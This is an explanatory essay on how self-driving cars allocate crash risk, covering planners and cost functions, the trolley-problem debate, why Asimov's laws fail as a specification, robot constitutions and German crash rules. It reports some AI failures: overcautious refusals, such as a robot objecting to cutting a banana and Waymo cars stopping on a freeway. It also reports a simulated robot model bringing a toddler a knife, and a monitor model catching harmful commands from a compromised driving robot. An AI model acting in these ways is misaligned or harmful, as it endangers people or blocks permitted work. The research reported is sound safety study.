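# Encoding and auditing crash-decision rules for self-driving cars

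## How a self-driving car chooses a path and who is put at risk

A self-driving car can do all of the driving with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that do this driving are called the car's automated driving system (ADS). The best-known fleet belongs to Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its driverless taxis had covered more than 200 million miles by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

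A self-driving car's software distributes risk among the car's passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists when it chooses a path. It does this before a crash and, to a lesser degree, during every ordinary manoeuvre. A crash-decision rule is any rule that determines how the car distributes that risk when harm may be unavoidable. Engineers can write the rule as a limit or a formula, or it can be an unwritten pattern in how a trained system behaves. Public debate about these rules has mostly focused on imaginary crashes in which the car must kill one of two parties, which are a poor guide to how the software works.

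### From sensors to a trajectory

An automated driving system (ADS) repeats the same steps many times a second, starting with perception, which turns raw sensor readings into a list of objects. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to capture the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture details that only an image holds, such as the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks speed and works through rain or fog. Software merges the sensor data and compares it with a stored map. It gives each object a position, a speed, a label such as "cyclist" and a confidence level, which may be well below certainty.

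The car then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds. A cyclist may keep straight, swing out around a drain cover or turn across the road, so a good predictor gives several possible paths and a probability for each.

The planner is the part of the ADS that selects a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. The car follows that trajectory for a fraction of a second, then the ADS repeats the whole cycle with new sensor readings. The ADS therefore makes a series of small choices even in an emergency, so a car that has begun to brake can still steer half a second later if a gap opens.

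Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large trained model that takes in fused sensor data, predicts how other people will move, and generates trajectories for the car. A slower component, a vision-language model that connects camera images with general knowledge, helps with unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn round even though the lane may be physically clear. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so they can contribute little in the last second before an impact.

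### Limits, scores and training

Developers can govern the planner's choice in three ways, alone or in combination. One is a hard constraint, a condition that every permitted trajectory must satisfy, such as staying on the paved road or never needing more grip than the tyres have. The planner rejects any trajectory that fails this condition, however good it looks otherwise.

A cost function is a formula that scores each trajectory so that the planner can pick the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the simplest case, a car trying to follow a desired path. Choose N moments in the near future, predict at each one the distance e between where the car would be and where it should be, square those distances and add them up:

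J = C₁ × (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²)

The planner chooses the steering that makes J smallest. The weight C₁ starts to matter once engineers add terms for delay, harsh braking or closeness to other people, each with its own weight. The ratio between the weight on delay and the weight on closeness to a cyclist determines how much of the cyclist's safety the car will give up to save a second. The difference between constraints and weighted terms in J resembles an old division in philosophy between duties that hold whatever the outcome and a morality that judges acts by their results.

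The third way is a learned planner, which makes choices with a trained neural network instead of written rules. Developers train it on recorded driving and in simulation, where it receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. The clearance it gives a bicycle results from these examples and rewards, not from a line in the network that specifies it. Someone still has to specify the rewards, so during training they do part of the job that a cost function does on the road.

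Companies disagree about how far to rely on the network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo also uses a learned driver, but it has added a separate onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

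Waymo does not list the validation layer's limits in either of its two posts. Limits are easier for an outsider to inspect than a network, but Waymo describes the layer itself as "AI-based". It also does not explain in either post what the car does when every available trajectory fails the check, which is the situation a crash-decision rule has to cover.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road while a lorry approaches from the other direction. For illustration, say each lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is 0.9 metres from the kerb, and the lorry is in its own lane, half a metre from the centre line. The gap between the cyclist and the lorry is then 3.1 metres. The car is 2 metres wide, so the planner has 1.1 metres to divide between the space it leaves the cyclist and the space it leaves the lorry.

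When a self-driving car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, moving away from one brings it closer to the other. If the car passes 20 centimetres from the bicycle, a wobble can put the rider under its wheels, while the people inside would barely feel the contact. If it passes 20 centimetres from the lorry, the car's own passengers are the likely victims of an error, since the lorry driver is fairly safe in a high, heavy cab. Either pass will almost certainly end without a collision, but the planner's choice of lateral position changes each person's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person.

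The car can also wait behind the bicycle until the lorry has gone. A careful driver would do this, and a hard constraint of 1.5 metres' clearance would force the car to do the same. Waiting delays the passengers by a few seconds and exposes them and the driver behind to a slightly higher chance of a rear-end collision. Whoever chose 1.5 metres instead of 1.2 has already decided how much delay to accept for whose safety.

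Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, about a similar case. A commuter is due at an important meeting, but the car is stuck behind a cyclist at half its speed, and double yellow lines forbid crossing into the empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the law. The framework that the researchers built from the interviews allows a car to deviate from the law when strict compliance would defeat more important values.

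Government Technology describes a similar case on a real street. A Waymo car came up behind a crowd of riders, and its software detected that one of them might have fallen. The car moved into the opposing lane to pass when that lane was clear. It then stayed there and drove past four oncoming vehicles in the lane beside it. Waymo said the car stayed there to avoid getting too close to the riders or cutting them off, and presented this as an abundance of caution. That caution was for the riders, and it put the occupants of the Waymo and the four oncoming vehicles at some risk.

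### Decisions made before the trip

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral principles into the decisions a machine makes for itself. It is usually distinguished from the ethics of the people who design and use machines, but the two are hard to separate in a self-driving car because the designers set the limits, weights and rewards used in its decisions.

A human driver who swerves away from a cyclist and into a lorry does so without applying a policy. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon said in Libération's *Voitures autonomes, par quoi serez-vous choqués* (2017) that our reactions in an accident have until now come from reflexes and unpredictable impulses, and that with self-driving cars we hand a machine a decision we have never made after reflection ourselves. Developers have time to think, sometimes years, so they can't claim they had only a split second to decide.

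The other difference is that a self-driving car's choices are repeated across a fleet. Suryana and colleagues observe that human drivers settle these trade-offs by intuition, one case at a time, whereas developers must encode them across all their vehicles. A driver who habitually passes cyclists too closely endangers the cyclists on one commute, but a fleet with the same habit repeats it often enough for even a tiny imbalance in risk to injure people. Cars in a fleet can also share a fault. Waymo recalled more than 3,500 vehicles after one robotaxi entered a flooded road, according to 6abc's *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* (2026). This applies to learned planners too, because even though nobody wrote out the policy, every car with the same trained network follows the same one until the next update.

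### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Most writing on the subject begins with the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs out in front of a tunnel entrance, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Researchers have asked the public about such cases in very large surveys. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 238 scholarly articles on the ethics of automated vehicles and found references to the trolley problem in more than half.

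Critics object that the trolley problem gives the car two options with known outcomes, whereas a real car has a whole range of paths and speeds, and only probabilities for where people will be and how badly a collision would hurt them. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that the circumstances needed for a trolley-type crash are "vanishingly unlikely" to combine. It adds that no such crash appears in the news or in court judgments, while about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016 from causes like drink and texting. In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Heather Roff, then at the Brookings Institution, argues that anyone who understands the mathematics behind these vehicles will find many design choices of far greater moral importance.

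The philosopher Rebecca Davnall raises a more technical objection in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019). She argues that, given the information available to a car at such a moment, braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice, so no dilemma remains. The physics gives her a good deal of support, because a tyre has a fixed amount of grip to share between slowing and turning. On a dry road, a car at 50 km/h can stop in about 12 metres once the brakes take hold. If it uses 60 per cent of its grip for turning, 80 per cent is left for braking (the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle), and it is still doing around 22 km/h at the 12-metre mark. It has also moved sideways out of its lane, into an area where its sensor data may be poorer.

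But the same arithmetic limits the claim. At 100 km/h the car needs about 49 metres to stop but, in the ideal case, only about 20 to move two metres sideways at full grip. At distances between those two, steering can save someone when braking cannot, provided the space alongside is empty. Davnall's conclusion therefore depends heavily on uncertainty about whether that space is empty, which better sensors reduce.

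Waymo's cars steer around people and obstacles. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* describes footage in which one swerves and misses a person who has fallen off a scooter into the road, and 6abc footage from May 2026 shows another steering around a wrecked car on a Los Angeles freeway. Waymo's co-chief executive chose both clips for publication. They show that the cars do not follow a brake-only rule, but not whether hard braking would have been enough in either case.

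Stopping can also hurt people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the records of 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that were serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it was nearly always because it had been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

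### Whether the choice ever arises

David Twohig, a specialist who has worked for Waymo, made the boldest sceptical claim in August 2026. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports his view that the trolley problem is a myth because a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up unable to prevent an accident. The site's own summary questions this, ending with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

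Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent another driver from hitting it from behind. A better reading is that a car will not have to choose between victims if it never drives too fast to stop within the road it knows to be clear. Engineers seem to have been defending this view ten years earlier, judging by Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). The rule is sound for parked cars and blind corners, but it can fail elsewhere. One of Techdirt's readers pointed out that a stone thrown up from the road can cut a brake line, so that the car needs more room to stop than it calculated. Oncoming traffic is a bigger problem. In a case from the academic literature, a bus swerves across a two-lane bridge and blocks a stretch of road that had been clear.

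The companies do not make the claim that Twohig makes. Martinho and colleagues at Delft University of Technology looked for official business and technical reports from the 66 companies that held a permit to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020, and obtained 86 documents from 29 of them. They read the documents for 21 ethical issues, then checked their reading with a text-mining program. Safety was the issue that most companies addressed, and none addressed fairness or non-discrimination. The companies described no trolley cases in the scholars' sense, but they openly acknowledged that crashes would continue. Toyota wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent crashes entirely, and Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, wrote that it might be involved in a collision at some point.

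Nuro went further than the other companies and published a crash-decision rule. If a collision became unavoidable, its vehicle could put the safety of humans, other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Martinho and colleagues suspect that Nuro could be this open because its vehicles carry groceries and no passengers. To publish a similar rule, a company that carries passengers would have to state how it ranks their safety against other people's.

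These documents are weak evidence of what the software does. Companies wrote them for investors, customers and regulators, the researchers left out blog posts and web pages, and the sample stops in 2020. They are better evidence of what firms are willing to say in public, and later public statements are similar. Waymo (2022) tests its system's ability to "avoid or mitigate" crashes that other road users start, and a crash can only be mitigated if it has not been avoided. According to Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), Waymo has said that it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. In January 2026 one of its cars struck a child. Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026) lists this among the technology's failures but argues that human drivers do worse.

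This evidence shows that unavoidable collisions happen, and the planner is still selecting trajectories in the moments before one. It does not prove that a car has ever chosen between two victims, and Twohig may well be right that no car contains an instruction to do so.

Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a proposal that accepts this but does not compare victims. The car may never breach the duty of care it owes to others. If someone creates a conflict, the car must resolve it with that person, so it may not avoid a bicycle by swerving into a car that was obeying the law. When someone has broken a rule, this gives a definite answer, close to what most drivers expect of each other. In the case of the cyclist and the lorry, nobody has broken a rule, and the duty of care does not determine how to divide the 1.1 metres.

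### Goodall's reply

The transport researcher Noah Goodall answered critics of trolley cases in 2016 and conceded most of their points, agreeing that the cases are false dilemmas with known outcomes and an implausible premise. He still thought them useful for stress-testing a proposed rule. For example, a car that always minimises total harm and has to hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet, which should make the rule's designers reconsider it. He rejected the inference that the ethics of these cars is a distraction because trolley cases are unrealistic. A driver who edges out around a jaywalker accepts a little danger for someone else's sake, even if she doesn't notice. A self-driving car makes the same kind of choice when it sets its lane position, its following distance and the space it gives pedestrians.

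Goodall proposed treating these decisions as risk management. For each action, the car lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the magnitude of each by its likelihood, and adds up the results, then compares the totals across actions. In his example, a car deciding whether to change lanes is 90 per cent confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, puts the chance that she will run into the road at 70 per cent, and is 98 per cent certain that its blind spot is clear. If the 70 per cent assumes that she is there, the chance of someone running out is 63 per cent, against a 2 per cent chance that the next lane is occupied. These probabilities favour changing lanes, but the choice also depends on how bad each collision would be and for whom, and no sensor supplies those figures.

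A 2014 Google patent describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, that moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. This presumably lowers the total expected harm. Over millions of miles, it also means slightly fewer crashes for truck drivers and slightly more for people in small cars, none of whom agreed to this shift in risk. If poorer people tend to own smaller cars, the rule unintentionally puts them at greater risk.

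Goodall has the stronger argument on substance. His critics show that a stark choice between two outcomes is rare and that braking is often right, but neither point applies to the case of the cyclist and the lorry. His argument about transparency has held up less well. He recommended risk management partly because, unlike machine learning, it produces calculations that investigators could request after a crash, so they could trace the logic and adjust the values. This is true of a planner built around a cost function, but the leading developers have since moved the choice of trajectory into trained networks, which may contain no table of magnitudes and likelihoods. That leaves investigators to examine the reward used in training, any limits enforced by a validation layer, and how the car behaves on the road.

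## Why Asimov's laws fail as a specification for a car

The best-known rules for machines that could hurt people are Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. He devised them in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell, and they first appeared in his 1942 science fiction story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires a robot to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which takes priority over the other three and protects humanity as a whole in the way the First Law protects individuals.

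Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, rewrote Asimov's three laws for cars by replacing "robot" with "automated vehicle". Gurney (2016), in *Crashing into the Unknown*, did the same with "autonomous vehicle". In both versions, a car may not injure anyone or let anyone come to harm through inaction. It must go where people tell it to unless that would break the first law, and it must avoid damage to itself unless that would break either of the first two. Neither writer recommends the result. Gurney reports that Raul Rojas of the Free University of Berlin suggested a fourth law, which puts the traffic rules between the ban on harm and the duty to obey. A passenger then can't order the car through a red light, but the car may run the light to save someone. Rojas acknowledged that his version had flaws too.

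Two engineers who build from the same specification separately should produce cars that choose the same trajectory in the same situation, and an outsider with a car's data should be able to tell whether it complied. Asimov's laws are short, and few people would dispute their order of priority, but that isn't enough to meet either requirement.

### What counts as harm, and to whom

Hard braking can give a car's passengers whiplash, which is a harm. Goodall points out that a car that followed the First Law literally therefore could not brake suddenly, even to avoid a collision. Asimov wrote about the same problem in "Liar", a story that Gurney retells. A mind-reading robot named Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells two people the lies they want to hear.

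Engineers can replace the word "harm" with a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how severely a person would be injured if a collision happened. A rule could then accept whiplash, scored at, say, 0.05, to prevent a broken leg, scored at 0.3. But the First Law doesn't provide this scale, and two engineers could build different ones in good faith.

The First Law also leaves "human being" undefined. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) points out that whoever defines "human" for a robot controls whom the law protects, and he mentions skin colour, height and accent as features that a definition could use. A car's perception software can narrow the definition without anyone intending it. If the software often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the car can hit someone in a wheelchair and still comply with the law as implemented. The software may also classify a shape at the roadside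 as a pedestrian with 60 per cent confidence, and the First Law doesn't specify how to treat a probable human being.

### A duty to act with no limits

The First Law forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, with no exception for distant dangers or dangers the robot did not cause. Read literally, it would require a robotaxi to abandon its route whenever its cameras detected someone on a wobbly ladder. A car with a radio link would have to respond to accidents on the other side of the city.

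People are also entitled to take some risks, as the philosopher Tom Sorell argues in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017). An elderly person may reasonably prefer risking a fall on a steep walk to living under constant supervision. The First Law would require a care robot to intervene, and it would likewise require a car to refuse to take anyone to a ski slope.

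Deleting the inaction clause creates a worse problem. Clarke describes a story in which officials delete it because their robots keep rescuing staff from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. Without the clause, a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then have no obligation to do so. Similarly, a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h has injured nobody so far, and without a duty to act it need not brake.

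The inaction clause therefore needs limits. It could, for instance, require the car only to prevent harm from its own movement and to stop after a crash. Nobody can derive those limits from Asimov's wording, and countries already disagree about how far human drivers must go to help strangers.

### When someone will get hurt whatever the car does

Goodall describes a bus that swerves into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can veer left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash only if the bus swings back in time, and that is unlikely. Otherwise the two vehicles collide at the corner, which carries a greater risk of injury than a full frontal crash.

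If the First Law forbids only injury that is certain, it rules out both driving off the bridge and hitting the bus. The car must then try to squeeze past the bus, which will probably end in a severe crash for both vehicles. If the law forbids any chance of injury, it rules out all three options and leaves the planner with no trajectory.

Herbie faces the same conflict when the people it has lied to demand an explanation. Every answer will hurt someone, and the robot breaks down. Gurney observes that a car that shut down would not prevent the accident and would most likely make it worse. According to Clarke, robots in Asimov's later novels avoid the breakdown by choosing at random between exactly equal harms and by protecting the larger group when more people are at risk on one side. This works, but it replaces a hard constraint with a cost function, since the robot now compares harms and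 picks the smallest.

### Ten in a million against eleven

Ordinary driving almost always carries a small chance of injury, but the First Law does not mention probability. The simplest way to add probability is to make the car choose the option least likely to injure someone. Orders and the car's own condition then matter only when two options tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

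Suppose a passenger wants to cross town and the car has two routes. The slow one takes 60 minutes and has a 10 in a million chance of injuring someone. The fast one takes 20 minutes and has an 11 in a million chance. Under a strict ordering of the laws, the car takes the slow route because its risk is lower. It would do the same if the fast route took one minute, or if the risks were 10 and 10.001 in a million. Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so the lower laws almost never affect the choice. Over a million such trips, the strict ordering prevents one injury on average and adds 40 million minutes of travel, or about 76 years.

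Staying parked may be safer than taking either route. If a parked car has a 0.1 in a million chance of being involved in an injury over the same hour, the strict ordering keeps it parked. Goodall makes this point with a car that won't shift into gear because leaving the driveway carries some risk. The passenger might then take an old car instead, at greater risk. A planner that allowed for this would make the trip, but it would still have to take the slow route.

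Designers can repair the rule by choosing the highest acceptable chance of injury per trip, T, and counting every option at or below T as satisfying the First Law. Those options then rank equally under the First Law, so the passenger's order can decide between them.

| T (chance of injury per trip, in a million) | Options that pass | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Staying parked | Refuses the trip |
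| 10.5 | Staying parked, slow route | Takes the slow route |
| 20 | Staying parked, slow route, fast route | Takes the fast route |

The routes, their risks and the wording of the laws are the same in every row. The value of T determines whether the passenger travels and how much danger other people must accept for the trip, so choosing T is the main ethical decision. Clarke noticed that Asimov's robots had to make a similar choice, because hardly any action was free of risk to a human. A robot had to judge how far it could breach the laws while keeping the risk tolerable. Asimov could leave that judgement to the robot, but a car's designers have to make it in advance. A company can therefore publish T, and an outside auditor can compare it with the injuries that occur.

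Below T, the repaired rule ignores risk completely, so at T = 20 the car would choose a route with a risk of 19 in a million over one with a risk of 1 in a million to save a single second. Designers could instead treat two options as tied when their risks are close, say within 2 in a million. But then a risk of 10 in a million ties with 11.5, and 11.5 ties with 13, while 10 does not tie with 13, so the car's choice can depend on the order in which it compares the options.

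It also matters whether T applies to each choice or to the whole trip. A planner that makes ten choices a second makes 12,000 of them in a 20-minute trip. If each adds a 1 in a billion chance of injury, the risk for the whole trip is about 12 in a million, which passes at T = 20 and fails at T = 10.5. Using a single T for "injury" also gives a bruised passenger the same weight as a dead cyclist.

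### Orders from anyone, and damage to the car

Under a strict ordering, any conflict with the First Law, however slight, overrides obedience and self-preservation. A car would have to refuse an order to drive home if the trip carried a one-in-a-billion chance of bruising someone. An empty car would have to wreck itself on a bollard to spare a pedestrian the same risk.

Asimov's laws also rank obedience above self-preservation, and the Second Law covers orders from any human. Clarke points out that an owner has no special standing under the laws and that another human could countermand the owner's command. Any passer-by could therefore order an empty robotaxi to drive into a river, as long as nobody got hurt.

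Asimov's own robots weigh the laws against each other instead of following them in strict order. In "Runaround", a robot called Speedy goes to fetch a chemical on Mercury and meets a danger to itself. Under a strict ranking it would carry on, since orders outrank survival. But Speedy's order was weak and its tendency to protect itself was strong, as Clarke explains. The two balance at a certain distance from the danger, so Speedy runs in circles until a human deliberately steps into danger and the First Law takes over. The fictional laws behave like the weighted terms of a cost function, with weights that change with the circumstances. Anyone implementing the laws would need those weights, which the text of the laws does not include.

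### Engineering objections and a moral one

To account for what the robots do in Asimov's stories, Clarke had to add further laws, including one that no robot may act unless the laws govern its actions and one that a robot must do the job it was programmed for. With these additions, the set was no longer simple. He expected that a real set would have to come from a political process and would probably consist of generalities too vague to program. He also asked how anyone would detect that someone had altered a robot's laws. The Zeroth Law makes such checking harder, because nobody can estimate an injury to humanity from a car's sensor data.

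*Want responsible robotics?* (Gorder, 2009) sets out three alternative laws by the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods, which move the responsibility to people. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to each person as suits that person's role. The third requires it to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly.

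The rule about roles would let a car refuse a passer-by's order to drive into a river, since a stranger would have less authority than a passenger or a police officer. An auditor could apply the rule about deployment, because it concerns a company's conduct and refers to standards outside the robot. But the rule is only as good as those standards, and by itself it does not help a planner choose between hitting the bus and driving off the edge of the bridge. Handing over control is little use in the last second before a crash, and a driverless taxi may have nobody to hand over to.

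According to *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), the Murphy–Woods laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The claim seems fair for the rule about roles, which leaves the robot to judge what is appropriate, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule about deployment, which binds only humans.

*The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) objects to the laws on moral grounds. It argues that Asimov rejected his own laws in "The Bicentennial Man", a story about a robot named Andrew who wants to become human, because he believed that a robot with Andrew's characteristics should not have to be a slave to human beings. This objection concerns robots that are moral agents, and a planner that selects trajectories has none of the characteristics that make Andrew's case persuasive. Even if an engineer met the objection by removing the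 car's duty to obey, the car would still need a definition of harm and a value for T.

### The stories were about failure

Asimov's defenders can reply that he wrote the stories to show the laws failing. Woods told Gorder that the laws are a literary device whose gaps drive the plots, and Goodall takes the same view. Asimov wrote that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories.

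Asimov chose his laws for the interesting ways they break down, so he isn't guilty of bad engineering. But rules chosen for that reason are a poor basis for a car, which supports the engineers' case. Clarke conceded that his analysis might seem unfair to Asimov, but he went ahead because roboticists and software developers knew the laws so well that the laws influenced their work anyway. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager.

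Despite the criticism of Asimov's laws, later rules for automated cars keep the idea of ranked duties. Goodall proposed that early automated cars follow rules that most people accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users come first. A numerical safety measure would decide between options that the rules leave tied. Where the rules conflict or do not cover the case, the car would brake and evade. Nuro's published rule, which can put people ahead of the vehicle's contents, is a similar ranking. Germany's law on automated driving also ranks duties, as do rulebooks, which are sets of driving rules that engineers arrange by priority.

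These rankings need thresholds as much as Asimov's laws do. If injury always outranked property damage, the rule would require a car to destroy a row of parked vehicles to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a sprained wrist.

### Robot constitutions

In 2009, roboticists said they weren't building Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English and nobody knew how to program that. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recall the remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because language models have since removed the obstacle. They give a model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, and ask it whether a proposed action would violate them.

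The researchers tested the idea with a benchmark named ASIMOV. For one part, they took still images from videos of everyday tasks, used an image generator to add a danger such as a chainsaw, and used a language model to propose good and bad actions. Other cases came from American hospital injury reports and science fiction. People judged whether the actions were undesirable, producing 1,140 labels. A constitution's score is the percentage of cases in which the model using it agrees with those people.

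Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.1 per cent with Asimov's three laws as its constitution and 83.6 per cent with no constitution, although the question was slightly different in the second case because the researchers could only ask whether the action was undesirable. They then told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly, so that any remaining accuracy had to come from the text. The score with Asimov's laws fell to 65.1 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The best constitution overall still scored 80.9 per cent under the same instruction. Its 128 rules, generated and amended by a language model, ran to about 300,000 characters, compared with 370 for Asimov's laws.

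Most of the three laws' success therefore seems to come from the model that applies them. On the hospital cases alone, adding the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent. If the laws were a complete specification, their effect would depend less on which model applied them.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model look for cases that break a rule and amend the rule to cover them. The model changed the First Law's ban on injury to a duty to "minimize harm", so that a robot surgeon could make an incision. This replaces a constraint with a cost function, as the bus on the bridge example requires for a car. Amendment helped several constitutions but not Asimov's, whose average over the normal and reversed tests fell from 75.1 per cent to between 67.7 and 71.9, depending on the number of rounds of amendment.

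In seven further cases, which involved driving, a second copy of the model had to catch bad commands from a compromised self-driving robot, such as one to hit a pedestrian or ignore a stop sign. With a four-law version of Asimov's rules, it got five of the seven right, and after five rounds of amendment it got all seven. It also got all seven with no constitution when the researchers had it reason step by step and warned it about tricks. The commands were plainly wrong, so the test did not cover a choice between two harms. The researchers write that no perfect constitution exists and that interpreting rules takes common sense. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

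A model that can explain a rule may still break it in a physical scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on a second version of the benchmark. The three leading models averaged 92.3 per cent at naming the likely injury in a written scenario. In another test, models were given a picture and a physical limit, such as the most weight a robot could lift, and asked to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. On video, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment for preventing an accident by an average of 0.75 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time, most of the distance it needs to stop.

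*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model for robots as the company's safest so far at keeping to such limits. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

Current models from another developer also behave worse when they act than when they answer in writing. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was a written hypothetical. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the tests to expose failures, so this is not a real-world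 rate. Still, the results give auditors good reason not to approve a car just because its model gives sensible written answers about the rules.

Response time also limits how cars can use constitutions. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control. A written constitution could still help a car decide whether to turn round at a burning vehicle, but for the last second before an impact, engineers need rules that a planner can evaluate in milliseconds.

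## What German and EU law already say about unavoidable crashes

Legislators in Germany and the European Union have also written crash-decision rules, which a manufacturer must satisfy to get a self-driving car approved. The German rules began with an Ethics Commission that the transport minister appointed in 2016. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired it, and its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in 2017. The report contains twenty non-binding rules, and the German parliament based its 2021 law on autonomous driving on them. A more detailed decree followed in June 2022, and the EU adopted its own rules that August.

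### Rules 7, 8 and 9 of the Ethics Commission

Rule 7 applies when the car can no longer avoid a hazardous situation. It gives human life top priority and requires the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. To apply it, the software has to sort what it detects into people, animals and things, and estimate for each trajectory the chance that someone gets hurt. This order is lexicographic, like that of Asimov's laws, so it needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which Rule 7 does not set.

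The Ethics Commission recognised that damage to property can injure people later, for example if a car hits a road tanker and oil spills, or if a crash cuts off a city's electricity. A planner that minimised all injury would have to predict such consequences. The Commission still kept its simple ranking of people above property, because engineers can build it now and it gives a good result in most cases. It also put highly developed animals ahead of ordinary property when no person is at risk, so a programmer would need a list of which animals qualify.

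In Rule 8, the Ethics Commission concluded that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the specific situation for anyone to program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. It based this on German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, though a court may later decide that, given the circumstances, she was not to blame. A programmer writes instructions in advance and for everyone, and can't turn a court's leniency in one case into a general instruction.

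Rule 8 contains no criterion that a programmer could measure. The planner will still select a trajectory, even if that means braking in a straight line. If engineers left dilemmas out of the program because of Rule 8, the outcome would depend on whatever the cost function or trained network happened to do.

Rule 9 has four parts:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
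- Nobody may "offset" victims against one another, which means accepting one person's death as the price of saving others.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk may not sacrifice people who don't.

A programmer can follow the first part by leaving those features out of the formula. The second and third are hard to combine because the car has to count the people on each side to reduce the number of injuries. The fourth requires the software to work out who helped create the risk. A robotaxi's passengers helped create it and someone sitting on a bench did not, but the report doesn't classify a cyclist or a pedestrian crossing the road.

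### The disagreement about numbers

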